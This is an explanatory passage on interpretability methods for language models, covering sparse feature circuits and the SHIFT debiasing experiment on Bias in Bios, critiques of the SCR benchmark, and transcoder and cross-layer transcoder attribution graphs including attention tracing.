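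Sparse feature circuits have been tested on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The test uses two datasets drawn from this collection. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier trained on it can get every answer right by looking at gender alone. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The task is to use the ambiguous set to build a profession classifier that also works on the balanced set.

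The classifier for Pythia-70M was a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the language model's activations while the model itself stayed fixed. Its input was the residual stream after the second-to-last layer, averaged over all the words of a biography. The probe had learned to detect gender, since its answers on the balanced set matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time.

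The circuit for this probe had 67 features, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. They removed, for example, a feature that was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", but kept one that was active on "nurse" and "RN". In Gemma-2-2B they removed 43 of 46 features. The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced set. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

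| Classifier | Pythia-70M, profession | Pythia-70M, worst group | Gemma-2-2B, profession | Gemma-2-2B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 56.7 |
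| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 5.6 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a probe trained on the balanced set, so it shows roughly what is achievable. With retraining, SHIFT comes within three points of the oracle on the worst group in Pythia-70M and almost equals it in Gemma-2-2B, without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Retraining uses only the ambiguous set, but it does not bring the bias back, presumably because the ablated features carried most of the information about gender.

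Both skylines use labels from the balanced set, which SHIFT does not have. For the feature skyline, Marks and colleagues used these labels to find the features in the circuit that contributed most to predicting gender, and ablated as many as SHIFT had removed. In Pythia-70M, SHIFT's human judgement did as well as this skyline on average and better on the worst group; in Gemma-2-2B it did slightly worse. The neuron skyline applies the same method to neurons. It was the only neuron comparison available, because almost no neurons were interpretable enough for a person to decide which to remove. It did badly even with the labels, because the neurons that helped most in predicting gender also helped in predicting profession. Neither skyline includes retraining, so the neuron skyline's 41.5 should be compared with SHIFT's 76.0 without retraining, not its 89.0 with retraining.

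Retraining matters much more for Gemma-2-2B. Ablation alone brought worst-group accuracy only to 50.0, and retraining raised it to 92.9. The concept bottleneck, a much simpler method that needs no SAE or circuit, reached 86.7, which is better than SHIFT without retraining. It scores each biography by its similarity to 20 hand-picked words, such as "hospital", "patient" and "tenure", and trains a probe on those scores. It requires someone to know in advance which concepts are relevant, whereas SHIFT only requires them to recognise an irrelevant one. The experiment did not test this advantage rigorously, because the people who labelled the features had built the datasets and already knew to look for gender.

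### Whether a successful edit shows that the circuit is right

A good explanation should let someone predict the effect of changing what it explains, and SHIFT passes a test of this kind. Researchers labelled the features by looking at what activates them and which words they promote. From these labels, they could predict how ablating the features would affect a classifier on groups of people absent from its training data. Ablating the same number of randomly selected features had no effect, so ablation in general does not explain the result.

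However, the edit tests only a small part of what a circuit claims, because it uses the list of features and ignores the edges. Marks and colleagues would have removed the same 55 features and got the same accuracy even if every edge had been wrong. The edit also doesn't depend on the circuit's account of how the model recognises a profession. Only three features survived in the Gemma-2-2B circuit, yet the retrained probe reached 95.0% accuracy, so it must have used information that the circuit did not describe. This is not a fault in a circuit for the original, biased classifier, but it means that most of the final accuracy can't be credited to the circuit.

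The task may also be too easy to need a circuit, because ablating features for individual words such as "she" achieves most of the edit's effect. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, repeated the Pythia-70M experiment with different parts of the edit. Of the 55 ablated features, 10 belong to the SAE on the token embeddings, where the model has only looked up each word. Ablating only these 10 gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, close to the full edit. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

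The post also reports a test that removes almost all of the model's contribution. Its writers deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the biased data that remained. With activations from layer 1, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, matching SHIFT with retraining. Accuracy was lower, at 86.5%, with activations from the layer that Marks and colleagues had used. On a different model, even a probe on just the embeddings reached 92.7% after the same deletions.

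These results mostly concern Pythia-70M. The Gemma-2-2B experiment used no embedding SAE, so the ten-feature edit has no direct counterpart there, though deleting words would be just as easy. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* attributes the problem to the dataset and suggests trying SHIFT where the unwanted signal is not tied to particular words, for example to make a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, less favourable to flattery. That seems the right kind of test, because success on a task that a pronoun filter can do shows only that the SAE has found the pronouns.

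The original experiment's random baseline ablated randomly chosen features of a trained SAE, which tests the choice of features but not the training that produced them. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes the same work as including causal editing among those evaluations. Running SHIFT on an SAE with near-random directions would add the missing control and show how much the edit depends on features the model really uses.

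### Circuits for behaviours that nobody chose

Agreement and gender bias are behaviours that researchers already had in mind. For the third test, Marks and colleagues used an algorithm to find behaviours in The Pile, a large collection of text. They kept places where Pythia-70M gave the correct next token a probability above roughly 74% or 90%, depending on the experiment. They dropped cases where the same pair of tokens had occurred earlier in the text, because the model could be copying.

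They then grouped the remaining examples by what happened inside the model. In different variants, they compared activations, SAE features, estimated effects on the answer, or the gradients each example would produce in training. The largest runs clustered 100,000 examples. They computed a circuit for each cluster with the zero baseline, which produced thousands of circuits with almost no human work.

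One cluster contains sequences that count upwards, such as a list of instructions that has reached "Step 3" and starts a new line with "Step". Its circuit produces "4" by combining features that detect that a repeated word was followed by a 3 last time with features that move from any item in a series to the next. Another cluster contains places where "to" introduces a verb. Its circuit has one route for words that can come directly before "to", as in "readers are asked to", and another for an object between such a word and "to", as in "would like Britain to". The two routes stay largely separate up to the last layer.

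In both cases the circuit showed that an apparently single behaviour was a mixture, which counts in favour of the approach. But Marks and colleagues report no scores for these clusters and circuits, not even for faithfulness or completeness, and call their evaluation an open problem. The full collection is on a public website without labels, and the paper discusses only a couple of examples in detail.

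A faithfulness score would help less here than it does for agreement. It could show that a circuit recovers the model's confidence in "to", but not whether the cluster is a sensible unit of behaviour. If a cluster mixes two mechanisms, its circuit will contain both, and we could not tell from the score which examples use which. The thousands of circuits therefore show that the method is efficient enough to run at scale, but they add little evidence that it is accurate.

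### How SHIFT became a score for autoencoders

SHIFT is awkward as a benchmark because a person must spend an afternoon or more reading features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the person with a language model that judged which features were interpretable. On SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the model's filtering made only a moderate difference, with a correlation of 0.81 between scores before and after it. Scores generally rose during SAE training and reached about 85% of their final value in the first tenth of training.

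*SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, includes the automated procedure under the name spurious correlation removal, or SCR. It starts with a probe trained on biased data, like the original classifier above. A second probe learns to predict the unwanted label, such as gender, and the procedure ablates the n SAE features that contribute most to this second probe. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the first probe regains:

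S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy on the intended label before the ablation, and A_abl is its accuracy afterwards. A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. The original results came from the full method, but they give an idea of the scale. For Pythia-70M, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and the neuron skyline would score 0.44. For Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT would score only 0.30.

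SHIFT was meant for cases where nobody has labels that separate the intended signal from the unwanted one, but SCR, its automated version, needs such labels to choose the features. SCR also doesn't use a circuit. It measures whether an SAE keeps two concepts in separate features. A feature circuit requires this separation, but demonstrating it is far from showing that any particular circuit is correct. A related test, targeted probe perturbation, extends the idea to several classes and checks whether ablating the features for one class affects the others.

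Chanin's 2026 audit of the suite casts doubt on whether SCR measures even this much. Chanin first ran SCR five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With 10 features ablated, the scores varied enough that two SAEs would have to differ by 0.031 for a single comparison to be reliable, and the average score was only 0.174. When four similar SAE designs were each trained three times and compared at this setting, a different one scored highest with each training seed.

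With 500 features ablated, the score also fell as SAEs were trained for longer, when it should have risen. With 10 ablated, it fell for two of the four SAEs tested. This seems to contradict the 2024 finding, but those training runs lasted about 200 million tokens, with most of the gain in the first 20 million, while Chanin trained for 1.5 billion. The score may rise quickly at first and then fall slowly.

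The most damaging test of SCR used artificial data with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and built a perfect one from the true features. With 10 features ablated, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the perfect one, though the scores still had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. With 500 features ablated, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. One possible reason is that a good SAE puts the unwanted concept into very few features, so ablating hundreds more can only destroy useful information.

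Chanin advises against using either test derived from SHIFT. The synthetic data may differ from a language model's activations in important ways, and the correlation for SCR ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 depending on how the data was designed. That instability is a reason not to rely on small differences in the score.

Researchers have nevertheless used SCR for other purposes. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) uses SCR with 20 ablated features, among other measures, to compare ways of training SAEs. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses it to follow how models change internally as they are trained on their own output. After ablating the selected features, this second paper adds back the SAE's reconstruction error so that the score reflects only the loss of those features. Marks and colleagues took the same precaution with error nodes. Researchers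 have also applied feature circuits to other tasks, including matching parentheses and tracking the syntax of a sentence.

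## How a transcoder circuit is computed

The edge weights in a sparse feature circuit come from gradients, and a gradient taken through an MLP layer holds for one input only. Dunefsky and colleagues designed transcoder circuits to get around this. Let z be the activation of a feature before an MLP layer, z′ the activation of a feature after it, and y the values inside the MLP. The usual gradient estimate of how much the first feature contributes to the second is

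z · ∂z′/∂z = z · (∂z′/∂y) · (∂y/∂z)

The activation z should change from one text to the next, but ∂y/∂z changes too, because it depends on which neurons the rest of the input activates. Integrated gradients give a better estimate of z's effect on y for one pair of inputs, but no information about that effect for any other input.

Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Suppose patching on one sentence shows that this feature helps activate another feature after the MLP. Researchers still wouldn't know whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames always do. They could average the effect over many sentences, but then they wouldn't know how much the connection mattered in each one.

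### Splitting a contribution in two

A transcoder computes z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec. Row i of W_enc, called feature i's encoder vector, determines when the feature switches on. Column i of W_dec, called its decoder vector, is what the feature adds to the output. Dunefsky and colleagues gave their transcoders 32 times as many features as the model's vectors have dimensions, and trained them on 60 million tokens of web text.

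A transcoder is easier to trace than the MLP, even though it also contains a nonlinear function, because its units are the features themselves. The only nonlinearity left is the ReLU that determines whether each feature is active, so researchers no longer have to follow a feature through thousands of neurons to reach the next feature.

Take a feature i′ in some later layer. Before the ReLU, its value is the dot product of its encoder vector with the vector entering its layer, plus a constant. That vector is a sum of everything earlier components wrote to the residual stream, so the dot product is also a sum, with one term per component. If the transcoder of an earlier layer is a good approximation, its features can stand in for that layer's term. The contribution of feature i in the earlier layer to feature i′, at the same token, is then

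zᵢ · (decᵢ · encᵢ′)

The activation zᵢ is input-dependent. The dot product of the two vectors is input-invariant, since it comes from the trained weights alone.

For example, if feature i has an activation of 3.0 and its connection to feature i′ is 0.4, it contributes 3.0 × 0.4 = 1.2 to feature i′. On a text where its activation is 0.5, it contributes 0.2. When feature i is inactive, it contributes nothing, but the connection is still 0.4. Researchers can look up connections without running the model, so they can compare them directly to find out whether English surnames would also activate feature i′.

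A positive connection does not guarantee that the later feature fires, because other features may push it below zero. The connection is also not quite constant, because transformers usually rescale the residual stream before each MLP and attention layer by a factor that depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this factor as a constant and estimate it by comparing the vector's length before and after rescaling. For a given later feature at a given token, the factor is the same for all direct contributions, so it changes their size but not their order.

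### Heads, vocabulary and paths

The formula so far covers only features at the same token. Information moves between tokens through attention heads, and each head does two things. Its query-key (QK) part gives every earlier token a score that determines how much the head attends to it. Its output-value (OV) part transforms the vectors at those tokens by a fixed matrix and adds them up, weighted by the scores. For a head that attends from token t to token s, the contribution to feature i′ at t is

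score(t, s) · (W_OVᵀ encᵢ′) · x_s

where x_s is the vector at token s. The product of the score and W_OVᵀ encᵢ′ acts as an encoder vector moved back through the head. Researchers can put it in place of encᵢ′ in the earlier formula to find out which features at token s contributed through that head. If the score is 0.5, and a feature at s has an activation of 2.0 and a connection of 0.6 through the OV matrix, it contributes 0.5 × 2.0 × 0.6 = 0.6.

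The calculation treats each attention score as fixed, although earlier features also help determine it, often very nonlinearly. Dunefsky and colleagues accept this limitation because the OV part still shows what information the head takes from each token.

Encoder vectors also give a quick way to guess what a feature responds to. Multiplying the model's embedding matrix by the encoder vector scores every token in the vocabulary by how much its embedding would contribute directly to the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list of scores a de-embedding. The Polish surname endings "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski" were at the top of one such list. The method works best for features in early layers, because a later feature may depend mainly on what intermediate layers have computed. A de-embedding leaves out those computations unless researchers first move the encoder vector back through the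 relevant head or feature.

To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature at one token of a prompt. They calculate how much each earlier transcoder feature at that token contributes to it, along with the contributions from the token's embedding and from each earlier attention head, counted separately for every token the head could attend to. They keep the N largest contributions, repeat the calculation from each, and again keep only the top N paths. In the invented example, if an even earlier feature accounts for 1.0 of feature i's activation of 3.0, it contributes 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4 to feature i′ along this path.

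After a set number of rounds, the algorithm merges the paths into a graph. It sums the contributions of distinct paths that share a node or an edge, counting each path once. The search is greedy, so it could miss a feature that acts through many paths that are each too weak to be kept.

### Linear computation graphs

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, built a similar system for GPT-2 small, using transcoders for the MLP layers and SAEs for the token embeddings and attention outputs. Once the attention scores are fixed, every edge between active features is linear, so they call the result a linear computation graph. They also note that the connection between two features is constant, which they call edge invariance.

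A feature's attribution score in this graph is its activation times the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that activation. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all the features. Ge and colleagues remove features that score below a threshold during the backward pass and stop the gradient at each one, so the scores of earlier features don't include effects that pass through it. They call this hierarchical attribution. Removing the low-scoring features only after the backward pass can leave features in the graph whose influence ran through the removed ones.

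For example, suppose the threshold is 0.1 and an early feature contributes 0.08 through one later feature and 0.05 through another. The ordinary method would keep the early feature because its total is 0.13. But if the second later feature's own score is only 0.05, hierarchical attribution removes the route through it. That leaves the early feature with 0.08, so it is removed too. On 20 sentences of the Mary-and-John kind, circuits found with hierarchical attribution recovered more of the output than ordinary circuits of the same size.

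Linearity also means that scoring these circuits takes little compute. Ge and colleagues prove that the attribution scores of nodes without inputs, such as embedding features and SAE errors, add up to the value of the output node, in the full graph and in any pruned version. They remove the errors first, since nobody can interpret them, and calculate how much of the output the rest of the graph accounts for. Because this does not involve ablating the model, other heads cannot compensate for missing ones, but the score is also not evidence of how the model would behave without the removed parts.

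Contributions can be negative, so a single one can exceed the total. Ge and colleagues found a feature active inside square brackets and traced it to an earlier feature for the opening bracket. At a token after a nested pair of brackets, the opening-bracket feature contributed 314% of the activation, while features for closing brackets contributed negatively.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method at Anthropic and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the separate transcoder for each layer with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features at that layer have activations

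a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

where JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what all features at layers 1 to ℓ write there:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

The training loss has two parts. The first is the squared error ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖², summed over all layers, where y^ℓ is the true MLP output. The second penalises activity, and is the sum over all features i in all layers of

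λ · tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · aᵢ)

Here ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of feature i's decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty increases little when an already strongly active feature becomes stronger. It therefore comes closer to counting the active features than the older transcoders' penalty, λ‖z‖₁, which grows in proportion to the features' activations.

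The main reason for letting a feature write to several layers is to shorten the graph. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude with depth, so the model has to keep amplifying a piece of information to stop later additions from obscuring it. Single-layer transcoders represent this as a chain of nearly identical features, one per layer, all of which appear in the graph. A single cross-layer feature can replace the chain, but it may also skip steps that the model actually takes.

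A CLT is much larger than a set of single-layer transcoders because each feature needs a decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In a model with L layers, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as single-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take 3,844 hours. They add that the rest of the method would also work with single-layer transcoders, or even plain neurons.

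*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) varies this design by directly limiting the number of active features to 360 per token, a total that the layers share.

### From the replacement model to a local copy

Ameisen and colleagues use a trained CLT to build a replacement model, which is the language model with ŷ^ℓ in place of every MLP output and attention working as usual. Its errors compound because each layer receives slightly wrong inputs, unlike those the CLT was trained on. Even with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, from which Ameisen and colleagues had excluded the easiest.

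To study a particular prompt they therefore build a local replacement model, which departs from the general one in two ways. They record the attention patterns and the rescaling factors while the original model processes the prompt, and use the recorded values as constants. They also add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate:

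e^ℓ = y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ

The local model's output then matches the original's exactly. Both models start from the same embeddings, and the first attention layer applies the same recorded pattern to them, so it returns the same result. This means the CLT features at the first MLP have the activations they had when the error was calculated, so ŷ¹ + e¹ = y¹. The next layer therefore receives identical inputs, and the same reasoning applies to each layer up to the logits.

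The match is exact regardless of the CLT's quality. If the CLT always returned zeros, the error terms would contain the entire MLP outputs. So the match cannot show that the features work the way the model does. Ameisen and colleagues compare this match to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere.

Another invented example shows how the steps can differ. An MLP receives two signals, A and B, and writes 2 · ReLU(A + B − 1), so it needs both to be present. On one prompt both equal 1, and the output is 2. The CLT has learned a feature that responds to A alone and writes 1.8, which leaves an error of 0.2. The total is correct, but the graph attributes almost all of the output to A and none to B. If B is then set to 0, the real MLP's output drops to 0, but the local replacement model still gives 2.0.

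The difference appears only when the inputs change. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore sets two criteria for a replacement model beyond closely reconstructing each MLP output. The model should account for the behaviour on its own, and perturbing it should have the same effect as perturbing the original. Ameisen and colleagues call this second property mechanistic faithfulness.

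### Nodes and edges of an attribution graph

The attribution graph is based on the local replacement model and has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token, the error terms, and the logits of the most likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is again an activation times a connection:

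A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Because s writes to several layers, the connection is now a sum. It has one term for each layer ℓ from that of s up to the last one before t:

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ (W_dec,s^(ℓ_s→ℓ))ᵀ · J_ℓ · W_enc,t

Here ℓ_s is the layer of s, and J_ℓ is the derivative of the residual stream at the target with respect to the residual stream where s writes. Ameisen and colleagues treat the attention patterns, rescaling factors and MLP outputs as constants when computing this derivative. It therefore includes every linear route between the two places, either straight along the residual stream or through the OV parts of one or more heads. It excludes routes through other features, because those features have their own edges.

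Suppose a feature at layer 3 has an activation of 2.0 and its target is at layer 6 of the same token. After rescaling, the dot products of its decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 with the target's encoder vector are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6. If routes through heads that attend to the same token add another 0.2, then w = 0.8 and the edge has a weight of 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6.

The weights of a feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the JumpReLU, apart from any constant bias. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, stress that these weights are exact, whereas those in sparse feature circuits are estimates. But they are exact only for the local replacement model, so any errors in how it represents the original model also affect the weights.

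The formula has become standard, with small changes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses it with cross-layer transcoders, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it with one transcoder per layer in a model that also processes images.

Ignoring the rescaling, only the part of the connection that runs directly along the residual stream, 0.6 in the example, can be the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this part a virtual weight. Virtual weights could describe circuits in general instead of one prompt at a time, which was the original attraction of transcoders, but they are hard to use because all features share the same residual stream. Almost any two features therefore have some connection, even if they are never active together.

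Ameisen and colleagues checked whether features connected by large weights occur together, using 1,000 features of the 18-layer model and about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a substantial share connected features that never occurred together, which they call interference. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear relation to games.

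Multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together made the list much more sensible. But the correction depends heavily on those statistics and moves some connections with tiny weights up the list. It also handles inhibition poorly, because if one feature reliably switches another off, the two will rarely be active together, however important their connection is. So the fixed connections that Dunefsky and colleagues isolated do exist in large models, but researchers need data about actual inputs to know which ones matter.

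### Pruning

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which to show, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge, then divide by the total of all edges into the same node, so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, A² contains the influence along paths of two steps, A³ along three, and so on. The sum over paths of every length has a closed form:

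B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

From B they read off each node's total influence on the output logits, weighted by the probability of each logit.

In an invented example, a logit receives 3.0 from feature f and −1.0 from feature g, so their shares by absolute value are 0.75 and 0.25. If f receives 2.0 from a token and 2.0 from an error node, each has an influence of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 on the logit. Because the shares ignore sign, the pruned graph can include features that lower the answer's logit, and two strong paths that cancel each other out both look important.

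Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep those that together account for about 80% of it. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the edges that account for 98% of the total. On average, this leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose both thresholds by hand. When they ablated every feature on 20 prompts, influence predicted the effect on the output better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the logit did. The scores for whole graphs are also based on this measure of influence.

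For long prompts, building even the full unpruned graph takes too much compute, because each active feature needs its own backward pass. Researchers instead start at the logits and work backwards from the most influential features found so far. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stops after 7,500 features.

The pruned graph typically has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the last step is manual. Researchers label the features and group those with similar roles into supernodes. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. All three promote an answer with a D, so the diagram shows them as a single box. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered everything they needed. The published diagrams therefore depend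 on human judgement, even though the edge weights are exact.

### What fixed attention leaves out

Attribution graphs are designed to show only active features, so they cannot explain an answer that depends on a feature staying inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found such a case in Haiku, where features for known people and facts suppress others that stand for "can't answer". This suppression appears in a graph only if someone suspects it and adds the inactive features by hand.

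The more serious omission is attention. Because the patterns are constants, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give an example of induction, in which a model repeats a sequence it has seen before:

"I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt"

After the second "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". Earlier research on small models found that an attention head does this by attending to the token that followed an earlier "Aunt" and copying it. The attribution graph has a strong edge from "Sally" in the first sentence to "Sally" in the output, but it doesn't show that the head attended to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt".

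The graph also fails to explain how the model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. It traces the answer "B" to the letter B among the options but omits the step in which the model picks out 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs are essentially useless in many such cases. Most graph methods still have this gap. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, also holds attention constant and leaves explaining attention to future work.

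### Adding attention to the graph

The scores that a head assigns are easier to explain than the frozen patterns suggest. Before the final normalisation, a score is the product of two vectors, one from the token that attends (the query) and one from the token it might attend to (the key). If both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs, and each pair contributes

a_q · a_k · (v_qᵀ W_QK v_k)

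where v_q and v_k are the directions of a feature at the query and one at the key, a_q and a_k are their activations, and W_QK is a fixed matrix of the head. Pairs that involve a constant or an error term make up the rest.

Ge and colleagues already used this in 2024 as a second step after tracing the OV paths. In one of their examples, the text contains "WebM", and GPT-2 small later completes another "Web" with "M". The feature pairs that contributed most to the responsible head's attention score combined a "Web" feature at the second "Web" with a feature at the first "M" that means "the previous token was Web". The graph for Aunt Sally lacks this part of the explanation.

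Ge and colleagues picked out the important heads one task at a time. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) wanted to find which heads carried each edge in a graph. This takes a lot of computation with transcoders, because an edge that spans several layers can run through any sequence of heads. In GPT-2 small, an edge can go through any of 12 heads or take the direct route at each layer, so an edge across five layers has 13⁵, or about 371,000, possible routes, not counting the different tokens it could pass through.

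Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by using SAEs on the residual stream of every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each path along an edge then passes through at most one head, so the edge's weight splits into a share for each head. But this gives up the linear path through the MLPs, so the gradients hold only for the given prompt, which is the problem that led Dunefsky and colleagues to transcoders. Kamath and colleagues had also tried keeping transcoders and adding features for the attention layers, but the errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs.

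Their method explains why Haiku follows a second "Aunt" with "Sally". At the first mention, some heads attend from a first name to the title before it, which marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, including "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for the name of an aunt or uncle only where these heads use it to choose which token to attend to, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others, probably because other heads otherwise compensated.

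The multiple-choice question gave a similar result. The relevant heads attend to a feature that marks correct answers, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice. It remained unclear how Haiku recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. The pairs also explain only a single score, while the final attention pattern depends on how all the scores compare. A complete explanation would also cover why the head did not attend elsewhere, which researchers for now have to look for by hand.

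Another approach replaces attention with a sparse layer, as transcoders replace MLPs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a layer called Lorsa that divides the work of the original attention heads among many smaller units, few of which are active at a time. Its developers call the combination of Lorsa and transcoders a complete replacement model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that the public website Neuronpedia can now draw such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Each attention unit appears as a node, along with the pairs of features that made it attend where it did.

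*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead of the method, training it further so that most of its attention links become exactly zero. Covering 90% of the attribution behind each edge took, on average, 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2. The graphs are far easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, and the original may do the same task differently.

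## What transcoder circuits have been tested on

Transcoder circuits replace a model's MLP layers with transcoders, so they depend heavily on how well a transcoder imitates an MLP. Researchers have tested this imitation, the features the transcoders learn, and the graphs built from those features. Most of the graphs describe a single prompt.

### Transcoders compared with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, each with a range of sparsity penalties. For each trained transcoder or SAE, they counted the features active on an average token. They then replaced one MLP layer's output with that of the transcoder or SAE, and measured how much worse the model predicted 3.2 million tokens of web text. A weaker penalty leaves more features active and harms predictions less. At a given sparsity, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs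 or better in all three models, and the gap seemed to grow with model size.

This is a little surprising, because the transcoder has the harder task of predicting the MLP's output, which the SAE receives as its input. Tuning may explain part of the result. To save compute, Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, and they acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on its collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, reported the opposite for the 2-billion-parameter model, where transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs did at equal sparsity. The two comparisons used different models and training recipes, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. The main argument for transcoders is that the connections between their features are linear, and for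 that it is enough that they are roughly as accurate as SAEs.

Dunefsky and colleagues also checked whether people could understand the features. They chose a transcoder in Pythia-410M and an SAE on the same layer's input that had nearly the same sparsity and loss, and took 50 random features from each. They shuffled the features and looked at the texts that activated each one most, without knowing whether it came from the transcoder or the SAE.

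| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

The samples were small, so 41 interpretable transcoder features and 38 interpretable SAE features are effectively the same result. Within those groups, 16 of the SAE features but only 6 of the transcoder features seemed to respond to a particular token whatever the context. That leaves 22 SAE features and 35 transcoder features with a more interesting meaning. This larger difference would be a real advantage for transcoders in circuit analysis if it held up elsewhere, but it comes from one layer of one model.

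### Guessing what a feature does from its circuit

Dunefsky and colleagues then ran what they call blind case studies. They picked nine random features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and tried to work out from circuits alone what each one responds to. They could run the model on texts that activated the feature and compute circuits for them, but they saw each token only as a position, such as token 37 of example 5701. They could also use anything computed from the weights, including the fixed connections between features and the de-embeddings, which rank the vocabulary by how much each token would contribute to a feature. They read the texts only after settling on a guess, since someone who reads them first will tend to notice only the parts of a circuit that fit.

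In seven of the nine studies, the researchers also did not let themselves check which first-layer features were active on a text. Those features often stand for single tokens, so a list of the active ones would have revealed much of the text.

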